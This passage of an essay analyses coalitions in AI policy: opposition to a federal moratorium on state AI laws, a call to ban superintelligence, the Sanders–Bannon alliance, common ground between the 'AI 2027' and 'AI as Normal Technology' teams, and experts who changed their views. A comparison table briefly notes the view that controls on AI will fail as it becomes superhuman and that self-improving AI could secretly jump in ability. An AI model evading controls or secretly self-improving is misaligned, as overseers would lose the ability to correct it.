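| Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors | States need the power to protect their citizens |
| Steve Bannon | Technology companies should not go a decade without regulation |
| Maria Cantwell, Democratic senator | States have good consumer protection laws, and Congress should write a national framework |
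| Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren, Democratic senators | It would be a giveaway to large technology companies |

Few of these reasons depend on the AI safety community's worldview, although the title of Woolf's article suggests that Trump's supporters had adopted it. Greene's objection would apply to a federal ban on state laws about almost anything. Paxton wants Texas to keep regulating AI lightly, and the governors said they supported "American AI dominance". Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, does object to AI itself, but on religious grounds. He considers it blasphemous to try to create something greater than the human mind.

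Cruz tried to save the moratorium by making a deal with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and add exemptions. The deal collapsed after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. Blackburn then joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

This result exaggerates how much the senators agreed. A few days earlier, The Texas Tribune had reported that a handful of the 53 Republicans could decide the outcome. Mark Beall, who lobbies for AI safeguards, told Woolf that everyone then realised the moratorium did not have the votes. Only one senator voted to keep it, so most of its supporters must have voted to remove it. The vote therefore can't be used to sort senators into groups.

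The alliance held when Sacks and his allies tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. In December, Trump bypassed Congress with an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and Bannon attacked the order.

Groups need to agree on less to oppose a proposal than to write one. If Congress passed strict national rules that overrode state laws, Cantwell might welcome them, while Greene would probably object again. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* presents this variety as a strength. The opponents coordinated, but they did not share the beliefs that Sabatier's definition of a coalition requires.

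### A call to ban superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Bannon among the signatories. Others included Yoshua Bengio, evangelical leaders and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

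*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes some of the supporters' reasons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposed prohibition was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, feared for "our common humanity", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral.

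They also seem to disagree about whether the ban should ever end. Bengio spoke of what scientists must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry saw no need to pursue it. Both could sign because the statement sets conditions for ending the ban but includes no prediction about whether they will be met. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 signatories. He notes that Nate Soares, who works with Eliezer Yudkowsky, would have written a different statement but signed anyway because he did not want a small difference to divide people who mostly agreed.

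The names are varied partly because of who did the recruiting. The Future of Life Institute highlighted the unlikely pairing of Bannon and Rice in its newsletter, and an organiser who wants a broad list has good reason to seek out well-known people from every side. Bannon's signature shows that at least one prominent right-wing populist supports the ban, but it is weak evidence of how many others do.

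### Sanders, Bannon and the new Congress

The same institute organised the September 2026 conference where Sanders and Bannon both spoke. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that both demanded tougher rules and attacked the power of the technology industry. But Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology. Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, describe their proposals as far apart. The difference matters because what a national ban achieves depends heavily on what other countries do, and cutting China off would probably make a treaty harder to reach.

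The two men agree more closely on data centres. Bannon supports a proposal by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban the construction of new ones, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Both camps worry about power and water use, job losses and surveillance, and both distrust large technology companies. Bannon's support had not won over Republicans in Congress, however. Sanders's bill had no co-sponsors in the Senate, and Ocasio-Cortez's version in the House had 14 supporters, all Democrats.

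Opponents of the ban treat its supporters as a single group. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir and a Trump donor, calls them the "BBC", for Bernie, Bannon and the Chinese Communist Party, and says they all want America to lose. He infers that they share an aim because they support the same policy, even though Bannon wants to isolate the Chinese Communist Party.

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan many new bills on AI and data centres. They may disagree on what the bills should contain, since Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) found them split in June between compromise and sweeping regulation. Party doesn't reliably predict Republicans' positions on AI either. Hawley already works on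 AI policy with the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, according to The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*.

Fear of AI also doesn't determine what a politician will do about it. When AI researchers issued a new warning about extinction in 2026, Senator Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", as The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports. Cruz had led the effort to stop states from regulating AI. Sanders responded to the same warning with a bill to pause AI development.

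Votes in the new Congress may reveal even less about beliefs than the 99–1 vote did. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says that any bill must survive a presidential veto and sees this as a chance for light regulation. A member who wants a ban might vote for a weak bill because nothing stronger can become law, and a member who wants almost no rules might vote for the same bill to prevent stronger ones later.

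### What two opposing teams agreed on

Two influential accounts of AI's future published in 2025 make very different predictions. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and their colleagues, describes a rapid path to superintelligence, while "AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts gradual change. The first team's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI would spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

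People from both teams nevertheless found eleven points on which they agree. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues set them out in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025. Much of the article concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and more cheaply. The table gives six of the eleven points and the disagreement that remains behind each.

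| Both teams agree | "AI 2027" | "AI as Normal Technology" |
|---|---|---|
| If strong AGI were in use within ten years, AI would not be a normal technology | This will probably happen | Building strong AGI requires slow feedback from the real world |
| AI will soon match experts on most existing tests | Some of the tests show how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores do not mean AI can do the job |
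| In 2029 AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight | Developers will probably fix this within ten years | It will probably take much longer |
| Nobody has solved alignment | Other controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman | Other controls can help manage AI |
| AI should not control critical systems now | People might hand over some decisions later, after rigorous checks | People will still have the job of controlling AI |
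| A secret, rapid jump in AI's abilities would be dangerous | AI that improves itself could cause such a jump | Outside bottlenecks would probably prevent it |

They also want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check AI systems, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Someone who supports such audits may therefore expect superintelligence within ten years or doubt that it will come in the foreseeable future. People in AI safety, by contrast, share most of the "AI 2027" team's fears but disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

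The workshop that led to the article is better evidence of agreement than the article's list, which was meant to show common ground. The participants spent two days in July 2025 trying to find strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised when they couldn't. This resembles the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that opposing experts agree more about the next few years than about extinction. But the article represents only five people, all of them willing to write with their opponents, so other supporters of each view may be further apart.

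### People who changed their minds

Group membership can also mislead because a person's beliefs move. Five well-known cases involve different kinds of change.

| Who | Earlier view | Later view | Change of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1998: reach the singularity as fast as possible | 2023: shut down the development of advanced AI | Helped to found a new one |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2012: critical of Yudkowsky's institute | 2016: his organisation makes AI risk an official funding area | None, since much of his group moved too |
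| Geoffrey Hinton | Before 2023: AI smarter than people is decades away | 2023: takes existential risk seriously | Joined AI safety |
| The "AI 2027" team | April 2025: median dates for AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031 | November 2025: 2030, 2035 and 2033 | None |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Early 2026: superintelligence is most of a decade away or more | November 2026: AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | None |

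Yudkowsky at first wanted AI developed quickly to relieve human suffering. In the 1998 passage that Justen quotes, he wrote that people were "screaming in pain" and that the singularity would solve such problems. He grew more worried over the next few years as he failed to find a way to design a benevolent AI, and in 2023 he wrote in TIME that a six-month pause was not enough. He had reversed his view of what people should do, but he still believed that superintelligence was possible and would decide humanity's future. He would therefore switch sides in a classification based on how fast people want AI to develop, but not in one based on that belief, such as Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL bundle.

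In a 2012 post, Karnofsky criticised Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, partly for neglecting the difference between an AI that works as a tool and one that acts as an agent. Field later found the same contrast among experts. In the following years Karnofsky came to take seriously the possibility of an AI catastrophe this century, and by the time Justen wrote, his organisation, Open Philanthropy, had given more than $530 million to work on AI risk. Justen adds that many other leading effective altruists made the same change. Someone who used the label "effective altruist" to guess a person's view of AI risk might therefore have done well in both 2012 and 2019, but only by making opposite guesses. Because so many people in one network changed their minds together, it is hard to tell how much they weighed the arguments independently and how much they persuaded each other.

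Hinton is the clearest case of someone who moved into a group. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he had expected AI smarter than people to be at least 30 to 50 years away, and no longer did. PauseAI quotes him saying that for anyone who takes existential risk seriously, "as I now do", it might be sensible to stop developing such systems. He has since put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10–20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His profession and past co-authors stayed the same throughout, so no one could have detected the change from either.

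Most changes of mind are probably less dramatic, like those of the "AI 2027" team. Within about seven months, they pushed their median forecasts for strong AGI two to four years later, which they attribute to recent events and improvements in their forecasting model. None of them left AI safety or stopped expecting superintelligence, so their affiliation still predicted their general outlook well, though it became a worse guide to when they expected strong AGI.

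The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved in the other direction. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress also counts against a prediction that both teams behind the joint article had agreed on a year earlier, that AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. People from opposing groups can all be wrong for the same reason, so their agreement may make a prediction seem safer than it is.

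### Following the same people over time

These five cases can't show how often people change their minds, or in which direction they usually do. The cases are known because the person was famous or the change was surprising. Suppose that in one year 30 out of 1,000 AI researchers begin to fear a catastrophe and 30 others stop fearing one. If journalists write about five of the first group and one of the second, readers will think worry is growing, although the number of worried researchers hasn't changed. People who lose interest in AI risk may also get less attention because they have no open letter to sign.

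A better estimate requires asking the same people more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute does this for forecasts, but it has not reported whether any participants changed employers, funders or communities between surveys. Repeated surveys of a movement help only if the same people answer each time.

No published study seems to have followed people who work on AI over time and recorded both their beliefs and their affiliations. Surveying a few hundred of them every year would show how quickly a guess about someone's beliefs based on their affiliation goes out of date. It would also show whether people usually change their views first and their associates later, as Hinton seems to have done, or join a group first and gradually come to agree with it.
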